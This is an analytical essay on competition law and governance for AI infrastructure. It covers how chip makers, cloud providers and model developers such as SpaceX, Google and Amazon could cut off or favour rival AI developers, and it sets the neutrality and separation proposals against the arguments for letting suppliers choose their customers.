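# Supply cut-offs by owners of AI infrastructure: competition law and governance

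## Who supplies AI computing power and how supply can be cut

Building and running advanced AI models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which provide the computing power the industry calls "compute". Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Most frontier developers rent at least part of their compute, often from a company that also builds AI models. Economists call a company vertically integrated when it sells an input and also competes with the buyers. A supply cut-off happens when a supplier ends, refuses, rations or degrades the supply of an input, whether or not it means to harm a rival.

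Some researchers would require the owners of AI infrastructure to serve their rivals, while others would let owners choose their customers. A third group mainly wants suppliers to be able to cut off a developer whose AI is dangerous. Much of the disagreement depends on who sells what to whom, and how easily the buyer could switch suppliers.

### The layers of supply

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at the same time, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD's competition committee, puts Nvidia's share of GPUs for AI at over 80% and its gross margin at over 70%. AMD, the nearest competitor, started later and has struggled to catch up. Nvidia also benefits because developers write their programs for CUDA, its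 own software environment, so a customer that switches to another company's chips may have to rework its code.

Cloud companies and AI developers buy the chips, and the largest buyers now compete with Nvidia. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design their own AI chips, which they have mostly kept for themselves or rented out through their own clouds. Nvidia has in turn entered its customers' business by releasing AI models, and it invests in companies that buy its chips.

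TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, manufactures most of Nvidia's chips. Jackson and Hogg report that TSMC has about 90% of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips, and that its management stated in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI) use its technology. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Suppliers at this layer seldom compete with their customers. TSMC does not sell AI chips under its own name, and ASML does not build AI models, although it has bought about 11% of the French developer Mistral. Samsung and Intel can compete with their customers, since both make chips for others and sell their own. Still, the companies with the most control over the supply chain have little to gain from cutting off one particular AI developer.

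Finished chips go into data centres, which supply them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Cloud companies own many of these sites, and some AI developers own others. The rest include sites owned by specialised landlords, who lease them to cloud companies and developers. Building a data centre and connecting it to the grid can take years, so a tenant that loses a large site may be unable to replace it quickly.

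Cloud providers rent out compute, storage and software, so customers don't need to own hardware. According to Jackson and Hogg, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud together have over 60% of the world market. Oracle also sells cloud computing, as do newer firms that concentrate on AI, such as CoreWeave and Nebius. A company with a large private cluster can also rent it out, as SpaceX did in 2026. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that Musk was reluctant at first, but that by the summer SpaceX was discussing a lease with Microsoft.

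Suppliers and rivals overlap most in the cloud. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its public share sale describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its suppliers, competitors, investors and customers. The company warned that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from what it orders. It has started to lease data centres more directly to depend less on these suppliers. The warning shows that Anthropic's management takes the possibility seriously, but it is not evidence that any supplier has behaved this way, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of.

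The last layer is model access, meaning paid use of another company's AI model through a programming interface (API). Frontier developers sell it, either directly or through cloud companies, and businesses of all kinds buy it to build into their own products. A software firm that builds a coding assistant on a developer's model may end up competing with the developer's own coding assistant. Cloud companies are also buyers at this layer, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use Anthropic's models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasted Anthropic's long obligations to its suppliers with its customers' freedom to leave at any time.

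### Who sells to whom in late 2026

| Supplier | Buyer | What the supplier provides | Where they compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | Cloud computing, including Amazon's own chips | AI models and services for businesses |
| Google | Anthropic | Cloud computing, including Google's own chips | Frontier AI models |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Cloud computing | AI models and workplace assistants |
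| SpaceX | Anthropic | Nvidia chips in SpaceX data centres | Frontier AI models |
| SpaceX | Google | Rented compute | Frontier AI models |
| SpaceX | Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open models | Nvidia chips in a SpaceX data centre | AI models |
| Google | Meta | Cloud computing | AI models and advertising |
| Nvidia | Nearly all of the above | Chips, networking equipment and software | Chip design, and to a lesser degree AI models |

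SpaceX is a new but already large supplier in the table. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported AI revenue of $7.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than the company earned from its satellite internet service Starlink. That figure includes both SpaceX's own AI products and leases. Udinmwen (2026), in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*, reported that rent from Anthropic and Google now makes up more than half of what SpaceX earns.

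Many of these suppliers also own stakes in their customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic. Nvidia invested about $800 million in Reflection AI (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*), which pays SpaceX to use Nvidia's chips. An investor has a reason for restraint because it loses money if it harms the company, but the relationship may also give it influence over the company and knowledge of its plans.

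Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to chart the whole network in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They collected over 13,000 public documents, such as news articles and press releases, and used a language model to extract every business relationship in them. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's share of all the relationships. An industry of *n* equal companies scores 1/*n*, so dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score. For compute and hardware the index was 0.054, so the 740 companies were as concentrated as about 18 equal ones. The equivalent number was about 28 for AI models and 38 for data.

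These figures count every relationship equally, whether it is an enormous chip order or a small trial. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show higher concentration. Their search also started from 36 model developers and covered mainly English-language pages. The ranking of the layers is probably more reliable than the exact numbers, and it agrees with the market shares that Jackson and Hogg collected.

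### The forms a cut-off can take

A supplier that wants to deprive a customer of compute, or that simply has other plans for it, need not switch anything off.

| Form | What the supplier does | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | Ends a contract before its term is up | Usually a good deal, because the customer loses capacity and may have to tell its investors |
| Non-renewal | Lets a contract run out | The end of the supply, if the end date is public, but seldom the reason |
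| Refusal of new capacity | Honours the existing contract and sells nothing more | Little, unless the customer complains |
| Rationing | Provides less than the customer ordered, or caps its use | Sometimes the effects, when the customer has to limit its own users |
| Slower or worse service | Delivers late, offers older chips, or gives repairs a low priority | Very little; ordinary faults look the same |
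| Price rise | Charges more, at renewal or for extra capacity | Changes to public price lists, but not to private contracts |
| Prior commitment | Promises the capacity to another customer, or to its own AI team, before the rival asks | Perhaps the other deal, but not who went without |

Some contracts make termination easy. Constantin reported that either party to the lease between SpaceX and Reflection AI can end it on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Refusing new capacity gets less attention than termination, but it may harm a fast-growing developer as much as losing existing capacity, and it can happen without anyone outside the supplier and the developer knowing.

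Committing capacity to other customers or projects in advance is the hardest practice to classify as a cut-off, because the supplier can truthfully tell a rival that it has no chips left. Jackson and Hogg see a real risk that, in a shortage, a cloud company or chip maker with market power could serve its own projects and favoured partners first, and so decide who is able to compete. But shortages also cause unintended delays, which look the same from outside as deliberate ones. Jackson and Hogg cite the British competition authority's finding that the supply of AI chips had failed to keep up with demand for three years. One cloud provider had to lower its expected AI revenue for 2025, largely because Nvidia had delivered chips late.

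Public records give limited information about who supplies whom, even for listed companies. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the regulatory filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named each other in only four of 18 relationships. In eight, only Anthropic named the other company; in four, only the other company named Anthropic; and in two, neither did. SpaceX has announced a contract worth $1.11 billion a month with a customer it did not identify, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026). Outsiders who cannot identify a customer are unlikely to notice if its chips arrive late.

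### Losing compute for training and for running models

Developers use compute to train models and to run them. Training creates a model by running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting it. Thousands of chips work on this together and exchange results continuously, so they need very fast connections and usually have to sit close to one another. Running a finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. Each request needs little computing, but there are a great many of them and users expect immediate answers.

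A developer that loses its training capacity can keep selling the models it already has. It can also save a half-trained model and resume training later if it finds another cluster large enough. The harm comes months afterwards, when its next model is late or weaker than its competitors'. By then it is difficult to prove what caused the delay.

When a company loses capacity for running models, its users immediately face outages or tighter limits, its revenue falls, and some customers move to a competitor. But this capacity is easier to replace piece by piece, since separate requests can go to separate data centres. Forlini describes software that Anthropic has built to spread its work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, partly to avoid depending on any one supplier.

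Losing the capacity to serve users can also hold back training. The same chips can often do either job, so a developer that is short of capacity for its users may take chips away from training. A developer that cannot serve its customers also loses revenue, so it soon has less to spend on its next model. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion and it spent $5.6 billion on compute.

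### The basic terms

In law, a refusal to deal is one company's decision not to supply another. The company may refuse to start supplying, stop supplying, or, in some cases, offer terms that no sensible buyer would accept. Companies often refuse to deal for ordinary reasons such as unpaid bills, and the law mostly allows it. The best-known argument for an exception applies to essential facilities, which are inputs that rivals need and cannot reasonably duplicate.

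Foreclosure means weakening or excluding rivals by denying them inputs or customers, or by making these more expensive to obtain. It need not drive anyone out of business. A rival that trains its models six months late because it could not get chips has suffered partial foreclosure.

In a hold-up, the supplier wants the developer to stay and pay more. Suppose a developer pays $5 billion a year for compute, another supplier would charge the same, and moving would cost $1 billion. When the contract comes up for renewal, the present supplier can ask for up to $6 billion for the coming year before the developer does better by leaving. A supplier seeking foreclosure would instead give up the developer's payments, or whatever part of them another customer would not replace, hoping that its own AI business will gain more from a weaker rival. To an outsider, a steep price rise could be either hold-up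 or attempted foreclosure.

Monopoly power is the American term for a firm's power to control prices or keep competitors out of a market. The European and British equivalent is dominance, which Jackson and Hogg define as the ability to act largely independently of competitors, customers and suppliers. Having such power is not an offence in itself, but the rules on what a single firm may do to its rivals generally apply only to firms that have it or, in the United States, come dangerously close to having it. How a court defines the market therefore matters a great deal. Nvidia would find it hard to deny having such power over GPUs, given its market share. The three big cloud companies split their roughly 60% share, so it is much less clear that any one of them has monopoly power, unless a court looks at a narrower market such as large clusters for training AI.

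To judge a particular cut-off, one has to ask whether the supplier can impose it, whether the supplier would profit from it, and whether it is lawful. The supplier's ability depends on the contract and on the customer's alternatives, because a supplier has no leverage over a customer that can quickly move elsewhere. Its profit depends on whether the gain from weakening a competitor exceeds the lost rent. A supplier often meets one of these conditions but not another. TSMC could halt production of nearly every AI chip in the world, but it would only lose by doing so. SpaceX would presumably like Anthropic's models to do worse against its own, but it relies to a large extent on Anthropic's rent. A supplier that lets a contract run out may seriously harm its rival without breaking any law.

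## The case for requiring suppliers to serve rivals

Some American scholars and former officials want to stop suppliers from harming rivals in this way by creating a neutrality duty, a legal requirement to serve similar customers on similar terms, even when some of them compete with the supplier. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research centre, has drafted bills that would create such a duty. He has argued for it with Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and internet companies. Most of their proposals concern access to AI models, and the reasoning would need changes to apply to chips and data centres.

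### From dependence to a duty

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, write that a start-up making a medical or coding tool seldom trains its own model, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and instead pays for access to someone else's. In the summer 2025 class of Y Combinator, a start-up programme, nine out of ten firms built their products around AI, and nearly all of those relied on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, cite figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures showing that these three suppliers receive 88% of business spending on model access.

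All three also sell applications that compete with their customers' products, such as Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. Ramzanali and Wheeler object to a supplier using its control of a model to hold back other companies' applications, but not to model makers building applications themselves. Investments create a similar conflict of interest. OpenAI's start-up fund has put money into Harvey, a legal software company that uses OpenAI's models, so OpenAI has a reason to treat Harvey better than it treats Harvey's competitors. These proposals' main example of a supplier acting on such a conflict is Anthropic's decision in 2025 to cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI reportedly planned to buy.

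Supply cut-offs could also harm companies that no supplier has cut off. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) points to economic models of "kill zones", markets in which investors won't fund a start-up because they expect a dominant platform to crush it.

Narechania and Sitaraman also argue against leaving the problem to antitrust law. American courts have read that law narrowly. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a complaint from internet providers that rented lines from AT&T. The providers argued that AT&T charged them so much for the lines, and its own retail customers so little, that they could not compete. The Court held that AT&T had no duty to supply them, and therefore no duty to offer them terms on which they could compete. Antitrust cases are also slow, and each one deals with a single company after the harm has happened.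 Victims may not sue if they still depend on the supplier for something else.

Mark MacCarthy is similarly pessimistic about antitrust in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), because even a monopolist can often lawfully refuse to deal with a competitor. It is also unclear whether any of the three model makers is a monopolist. Anthropic, the largest, had 40% of the spending in the Menlo figures. Supporters of neutrality therefore want a rule that applies in advance and doesn't depend on proof of monopoly. Ramzanali and Rajan consider a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulation, court orders in antitrust cases and voluntary promises, but prefer an act of Congress because it would bind every provider at once.

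The weakest step in the argument is the claim that rivals depend on the supplier. MacCarthy concedes that refusing to supply a rival might not shut it out today, since a developer that loses one model can switch to either of two others of similar quality, or to cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. But he argues that the three American companies are all moving into the same business applications and could all decide to exclude the same competitors. Ramzanali and Rajan add that the market could become a "serial monopoly", in which one company after another leads for a few months. A coding start-up without access to the best model could permanently lose its customers during that time. That is plausible for coding tools, whose users quickly notice a better model. But it only shows that losing a supplier can harm a start-up, not that the supplier is essential. For now, the case for neutrality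 in model access rests more on preventing a future problem than on measured harm.

### What the proposals would ban

Ramzanali and Rajan's draft statute borrows its central rule from the Communications Act of 1934, which regulated telephone companies. A model provider could not discriminate unjustly or unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers. The provider's own applications count as customers, so Anthropic would have to treat a competing coding assistant much as it treats Claude Code. Taken together with Ramzanali and Wheeler's list, the proposals would forbid a provider to:

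- give similar customers different prices, speeds, usage limits, reliability or model versions without a good reason;
- cut off a customer because it competes with the provider in another market;
- favour companies that it owns, invests in or works with when computing power is short;
- use private information about a customer's business to build a competing product;
- charge customers for switching to another model or for using several, or make them buy an unrelated product to get access.

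Providers would also have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service and setting priorities. They could still sell a faster service at a higher price. They would not have to serve organisations that a foreign adversary controls or that appear on certain government lists, and they could act against fraud, illegal activity and security incidents. The draft has no exception for a provider that believes a customer's AI is unsafe. It also does not clearly exempt a provider from serving a competitor that wants to train its own model on the provider's answers, which would threaten the provider's business more than a rival application would.

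The draft sets no minimum size or market share for the companies it covers. That avoids years of argument over whether a company has monopoly power, but it also puts duties on small developers whose customers could easily leave. Much also depends on how courts interpret "similarly situated". Ramzanali and Rajan maintain that their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, but a court might decide that a start-up about to join OpenAI is in a different situation from an independent one.

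### Inns, telegraphs and telephones

Neutrality duties are much older than AI. A common carrier is a business that must carry anyone's goods or messages on equal terms. English courts had placed a similar duty on innkeepers by the fourteenth century. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required American railways to charge reasonable rates and forbade them to discriminate between customers.

Ramzanali (2026), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, told a Senate subcommittee how the principle of nondiscrimination passed from one communications technology to the next. Samuel Morse's telegraph company promised in its 1846 bylaws that "the first to come shall be first served". New York wrote the principle into law in 1848, and in 1860 Congress made it a condition of its subsidy for a transcontinental telegraph line. Connecticut extended its telegraph law to telephones in 1879 by adding the words "or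 telephone". In the *Carterfone* decision of 1968, the FCC stopped AT&T from discriminating against other companies' equipment on its network, which helped create a market for answering machines, fax machines and modems. In recent years the FCC has repeatedly adopted and repealed "net neutrality" rules, which bar internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful content or selling priority. A federal appeals court struck down the legal basis for the latest version in 2025.

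This history supports the proposals because it shows that legislators did not always wait for proof of monopoly before regulating. Innkeepers usually had competitors, and the telegraph was only a few years old when New York regulated it. *Carterfone* is probably the closest precedent for AI, because it involved a company that controlled a network and wanted to keep other firms from building on it.

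Many customers of railways and telephone companies had only one line to choose from. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Ramzanali and Rajan cite scholars who see features of this in AI. Training a model is a large one-time cost, while serving an additional customer costs comparatively little, so the company with the most customers can spread its costs most widely. But several firms can coexist despite high fixed costs if the market is large enough for each to earn them back. The market shares in *AI Neutrality* suggest competition. OpenAI's share of spending fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, as customers moved to Anthropic and Google. A farmer with only one railway nearby could not have switched in this way. Ramzanali himself called the telecommunications precedents "imperfect analogs".

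### Applying the argument to chips and data centres

Ramzanali and Rajan wrote their draft for models, although they think some of their points apply to other parts of the supply chain. The argument is in one respect stronger for compute, because a software company can usually switch models faster than a frontier developer can replace a large training cluster. Open models don't remove this dependence because, as Narechania and Sitaraman observe, they still have to run on chips and clouds that a few large companies control. There is also some evidence of unequal treatment. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali 2025) reports an FTC finding that one of the three biggest cloud companies gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a large AI partner.

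Suppliers with market power seldom compete with their customers, though. Nvidia has market power, and Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that chip designers and manufacturers should have to serve customers equally while chips are scarce. But Nvidia earns little from AI models compared with chips, so it has a weak motive to hold back a model developer. It has a stronger motive to disfavour cloud companies that design their own chips. Google competes directly with Anthropic in frontier models, but Ramzanali's figures give it only 11% of the cloud market at the end of 2024, against 31% for Amazon and 24% for Microsoft. A developer may still be unable to leave Google quickly, because it has adapted its software to Google's chips or because no other supplier has spare capacity. That is a reason to look at each developer's alternatives as well as overall market shares.

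Equal treatment is also harder to define for compute. A telegraph message occupied the line for a few minutes, whereas a training run can occupy thousands of chips for months. In a shortage some customers have to go without, and a duty to treat them equally doesn't settle which ones. Serving them in order of arrival would reward whoever signed the longest contract first. Sharing out the chips in proportion to orders would encourage everyone to order more than they need. Thousands of software companies buy model access from a public price list, but only a handful of developers negotiate for very large clusters, and a supplier could almost always find some difference between those developers that justified different terms.

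Ramzanali's plan for the cloud deals with part of this. He would forbid cloud companies from discriminating between similar customers in access, price or quality, or reserving scarce supply for preferred ones, and would make them disclose how they set priorities. He would also ban discounts for customers that commit to spending a certain amount, since these make it expensive for an ordinary business to leave. Applying that ban to frontier developers could backfire, because their long commitments help suppliers finance new data centres, and a developer that takes on such a risk will expect a lower price in return.

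The plan might not cover some important suppliers. Its draft bill adopts an existing definition of cloud computing, and the one in common official use describes a shared pool of resources that customers can obtain quickly and with little help from the provider. An individually negotiated lease of Nvidia chips in a SpaceX data centre doesn't obviously fit that description.

### Separating infrastructure from AI development

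A neutrality duty forbids a supplier to act on its conflict of interest, while separate ownership would remove the conflict. Ramzanali would prohibit any company from owning both a cloud business and the AI models, AI applications or finished software that depend on cloud services. The separated companies could not share staff or directors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would each have to give up either their cloud business or much of the rest of their AI business.

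The best-known model is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which, with one exception, barred railways from carrying goods produced by companies in which they held a stake. A railway that owned a coal mine could no longer give its own coal better service. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer this kind of separation for the cloud mainly because a regulator can check it easily. Ownership is a matter of record, but it is much harder to find out whether Google's engineers handled Anthropic's order as promptly as one from their own AI team. An independent cloud company could still favour some customers or charge others prohibitive prices, so Narechania and Sitaraman would combine separation with a neutrality duty. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* likewise calls for governments to regulate the cloud as a utility.

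Some supporters of neutrality don't want separation, and others want it only for particular parts of the industry. MacCarthy rejects a ban on model makers selling applications, because model makers bring useful skills to areas such as coding. Ramzanali wants separation for the cloud but only neutrality between models and applications. The American Action Forum's *Dark Clouds Ahead* opposes separation for the cloud too, warning that customers could lose the lower costs that large cloud companies provide. It recommends using existing antitrust law against specific bad practices.

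Ramzanali thinks shareholders might even gain from a break-up. Some customers avoid buying from a competitor's cloud, and investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts. But if the gains were clear, at least one of the three companies would probably have split up voluntarily.

A larger problem is that neither of his remedies would apply to a company that uses its data centres only for itself. He accepts this because firms of all sizes run their own computers, and a rule covering them all would be hard to administer. But a supplier could then easily avoid the rules by renting to nobody. If the rules did cover SpaceX's leases, SpaceX could end the leases and keep both its data centres and its AI models, and Anthropic would lose the capacity it now has there.

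## The case for letting suppliers choose their customers

If a company can escape a neutrality duty by renting to nobody, it may well do so, and critics of forced sharing think it would also build less. They would let the owner of a data centre or an AI model choose its customers, as most businesses can, and rely on competition between suppliers to protect buyers. Anthropic acted on this view when it cut off Windsurf. Ramzanali and Wheeler quote an Anthropic cofounder, who said it would be "odd" to sell its model Claude to a company moving towards a rival. The fuller arguments come from American judges and law professors, who developed most of them for older industries such as telephones.

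### The objections to forced sharing

The best-known statement of these arguments is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 law required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors at prices close to cost. In late 1999 competitors complained that Verizon was not filling many of their orders, and regulators made it pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T, one of the competitors, then sued Verizon under antitrust law and lost.

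Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in *Trinko* gave three reasons for caution about forcing companies to deal with rivals. If companies have to share what they build, they and their rivals may both invest less. Courts would have to set prices, quantities and other terms, which they are badly equipped to do. And making competitors negotiate with each other may help them collude. *Clarifying Trinko as Precedent in EHR and AI Memory Duty to Deal* (Abrams, 2025) regards this part of the opinion as a rhetorical warning, not binding precedent. But American courts have mostly accepted similar arguments in recent decades, according to *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (Erik Hovenkamp, 2022).

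Scalia relied partly on Phillip Areeda, a Harvard law professor who had attacked the essential facilities doctrine in a 1989 article, "Essential Facilities: An Epithet in Need of Limiting Principles". Areeda complained that no court had given a consistent rationale for the doctrine or examined its social costs and benefits. He called it "less a doctrine than an epithet" (quoted in Albeck's *Defining "Essential Facilities" after Trinko*). He proposed six limits, including that courts should order sharing only in very exceptional cases, consider the owner's reasons for refusing, and never impose a duty that they cannot explain or reasonably supervise.

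Nachbar (2023), in *Essential Facilities and the Law of the Hammer*, finds some of these limits hopelessly vague, but he shares Areeda's dislike of the doctrine. Calling a facility "essential" draws attention to how badly the rival needs it and away from why the owner refused. A cloud company might turn Anthropic away to weaken it, or because it has already promised the chips to someone else. Anthropic needs the chips equally in both cases, so one can't tell from its need whether the refusal was anticompetitive.

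### Investment in data centres

AI infrastructure takes enormous investment. Jackson and Hogg cite estimates that this investment added about 1.1% to 1.2% to American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, more than internet infrastructure added around 2000. Nobody knows how much of this spending will pay off, and forced sharing can make a risky project unattractive even at a price that covers the owner's costs.

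Suppose a company can build a data centre for $10 billion. The site will be worth $16 billion if demand for AI is strong and $6 billion if it is weak. If both are equally likely, the average is $11 billion, so the company builds. Now suppose a law lets rivals rent the site at close to cost. They will only want to do so if demand is strong, so the owner would have to share the gain from strong demand but still bear the whole loss from weak demand. If sharing reduces the site's value to its owner under strong demand to $12 billion, the average falls to $9 billion and the company doesn't build.

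The neutrality proposals for AI would do less damage than this, because most of them don't cap prices. A supplier could charge what it liked as long as similar customers paid the same. But a supplier with its own AI business could then set a very high price for everyone, since whatever its own AI team paid would stay within the company. To prevent that, a regulator would have to decide whether the price was reasonable, and investors would again have to worry about a cap.

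Buyers might also invest less. If the law guaranteed Anthropic access to Google's and Amazon's data centres, Anthropic would have less reason to lease its own sites or to write software that runs on several companies' chips.

The historical evidence on whether forced sharing reduces investment is mixed. A paper on the website of the U.S. Department of Justice argues that the 1996 telephone law slowed investment, especially in broadband, and mainly benefited lawyers, lobbyists and experts. OECD's *The Essential Facilities Concept* (1996) summarises contrary testimony from an economist who had studied patents for forty years. According to the economist, companies generally did not do less research after American courts ordered them to license their patents in antitrust cases, although the orders seldom changed the structure of the industry either. Neither example fits compute very well. Telephone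 companies such as Verizon had inherited their networks from a protected monopoly, whereas the owners of AI data centres are risking their own money. And any number of companies can use a patent at once, but a chip that is working for Anthropic can't work for Google at the same time.

Supporters of access can reply that a duty to supply does little harm once the owner has recovered its investment. Nvidia has probably recovered its investment in its current chips, given its gross margin of over 70%, but owners of data centres that opened in the past year or two are less likely to have done so. Even a duty that applied only after that point would affect investment in later projects, because investors would expect the same treatment if they succeeded.

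Ramzanali told the Senate in July 2026 that the world has an AI "overinvestment bubble". If he is right, building somewhat less AI infrastructure would do little harm. But a bubble would also weaken the case for a duty to supply, because its collapse would leave plenty of spare capacity and suppliers would compete for customers.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a related argument about AI models in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They point out that other developers can match the best model about six months later at a fraction of the cost, so the leader has little time to earn back what it spent. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won a Nobel Prize in 2025 partly for showing that some market power can encourage innovation by rewarding it, much as a patent does. Goldstein and Salib would leave the market for models alone for now, and think regulating prices and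 quality would be especially harmful.

Their article deliberately leaves out chips and cloud computing, but its evidence has an awkward implication for those markets. If followers are only six months behind, a supplier that delays a leading developer's next model by six months can eliminate that developer's lead.

### Terms that keep changing

A judge who ordered a cloud company to serve a rival would have to set the terms. Besides the price, a contract for a large cluster has to settle which chips the developer gets, how they are connected, when they arrive and how quickly the supplier repairs them. New chips come out and shortages come and go, so terms that were fair in January may be unfair by June. Rapid change also affects any finding that a supplier is dominant. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, notes that digital products change every few months,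 so a company's current market share may be a poor guide to its position next year.

Nachbar argues that access rules work only if the need for access, and what counts as access, stay fairly stable. When the FCC required AT&T to carry other companies' services on its telephone network, the agency spent years defining how they could connect, and Nachbar considers that a comparatively simple case. In *Essential Facilities*, Lipsky and Sidak (1999) think forced sharing is most useful where many competitors already share a facility, it has spare capacity, and the newcomer wants the same terms as everyone else. Access to AI models fits this description fairly well when the provider has enough chips, but access to large training clusters does not, because they are scarce and each customer negotiates its own terms.

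Courts could also punish innocent suppliers. The Supreme Court warned that a telephone company might be slow to fill a rival's order for reasons unrelated to excluding that rival. In AI, chip shortages cause many such delays. If a late delivery to a competitor could lead to an antitrust case, a supplier might prefer customers that don't compete with it.

The best reply is that a company that already sells to the public has shown it can set terms. The Supreme Court drew this distinction when it contrasted Verizon with an electricity company and a ski resort operator that had refused to sell rivals something they already sold to other customers. Verizon had never offered the network parts in question for sale, and had to design new systems to provide them. Cloud companies and model developers are more like the electricity company. A court could order Anthropic to serve a software company at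 its published prices, and it could use SpaceX's existing contracts as a starting point for new ones. In a 1996 submission to the OECD, the American government similarly argued that an owner's past provision of access may be strong evidence that it can provide access again.

This largely answers the objection for model access, but only partly for compute. An old contract shows what both sides once accepted, but not what the chips should cost at renewal or who should go without if there are too few.

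A regulator might be able to supervise a duty even where courts can't. Areeda worried that judges would have to act like a regulatory agency, but Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to create the duty, and Congress could put an agency in charge of it. In *Trinko* the Supreme Court saw little need for antitrust law partly because two regulators had already dealt with Verizon. No American regulator has similar powers over AI compute. The FCC's long struggle with AT&T suggests that an agency would find the job hard too, but it could at least employ engineers and revise its rules without waiting for a lawsuit.

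### Negotiations between competitors

When a developer orders a large cluster, its supplier learns roughly when the next model will be trained and how big it could be. The developer learns about the supplier's prices and spare capacity. Competitors could use such information to avoid each other's customers or to slow down together. The risk is greater when there are few competitors. Goldstein and Salib count only three or four companies at the frontier. Jackson and Hogg expect collusion to become more likely as parts of the AI supply chain become standardised, particularly where a few companies dominate.

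However, these companies already deal with each other, so a duty to supply would add few negotiations, and published prices could replace some private negotiations. The companies' investments in rivals may be a bigger threat to competition. According to Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and Google's parent company reported similar gains of about $28.7 billion. A supplier that profits this much from a rival's success has a reason to compete less hard, whether or not the law requires it to supply that rival.

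Opponents of regulation do not always distrust cooperation between competitors, either. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued in a submission to American agencies that companies can speed up AI research by pooling compute and other resources. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, wants developers to share compute for safety work and reports that they worry about breaking antitrust law if they do. Companies this cautious about safety research would probably be careful in supply negotiations too.

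Collusion is therefore the least persuasive of the Supreme Court's three objections when applied to AI. A narrower rule could deal with much of the risk, for example by barring a cloud company's sales staff from telling its AI team what a rival has ordered.

### Voluntary trade and new suppliers

Opponents of a duty to supply also argue that the market already provides what such a duty would require. *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) examines partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers up to the end of 2025, especially the one between Microsoft and OpenAI. Barnett sees these partnerships as a sensible division of labour, in which the large companies supply money and compute and the developers supply expertise. Most developers work with several large companies and are not exclusively committed to any of them, so it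 is harder for one supplier to shut them out. Barnett adds that leaders in digital markets often fall quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone appeared in 2007.

Events in 2026 seem to support him. SpaceX began renting compute to two of its main competitors, and Google sells it to Meta as well as Anthropic. New cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius have entered the market. Google's chips now compete with Nvidia's, and Goldstein and Salib cite this as an example of a vertically integrated company adding to competition. Google might never have developed those chips without an AI business that needed them, which is an argument against forcing companies to separate their chip and AI businesses.

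But voluntary sales only show that selling to rivals is profitable at the moment. SpaceX can rent out so many chips because it doesn't need them for its own models, and that could change if the models become more popular. Having several suppliers protects a developer from a cut-off only if the remaining ones can take over the work, which is doubtful during a shortage. The new cloud companies are still small compared with the three largest, which are committing trillions of dollars to new data centres, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence*.

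New suppliers may also arrive too late. A data centre can take years to build, but a lease like Reflection AI's can end on 90 days' notice. By the time a new site opens, the developer may have lost its customers and its best researchers.

One answer is that antitrust law exists to protect competition, not any particular company. A senior European official, quoted in the OECD's 1996 report, thought a dominant company should have to supply a rival if refusing would force out one of very few competitors, but not if one more competitor would make little difference. There are only about four frontier developers, so losing one would probably matter.

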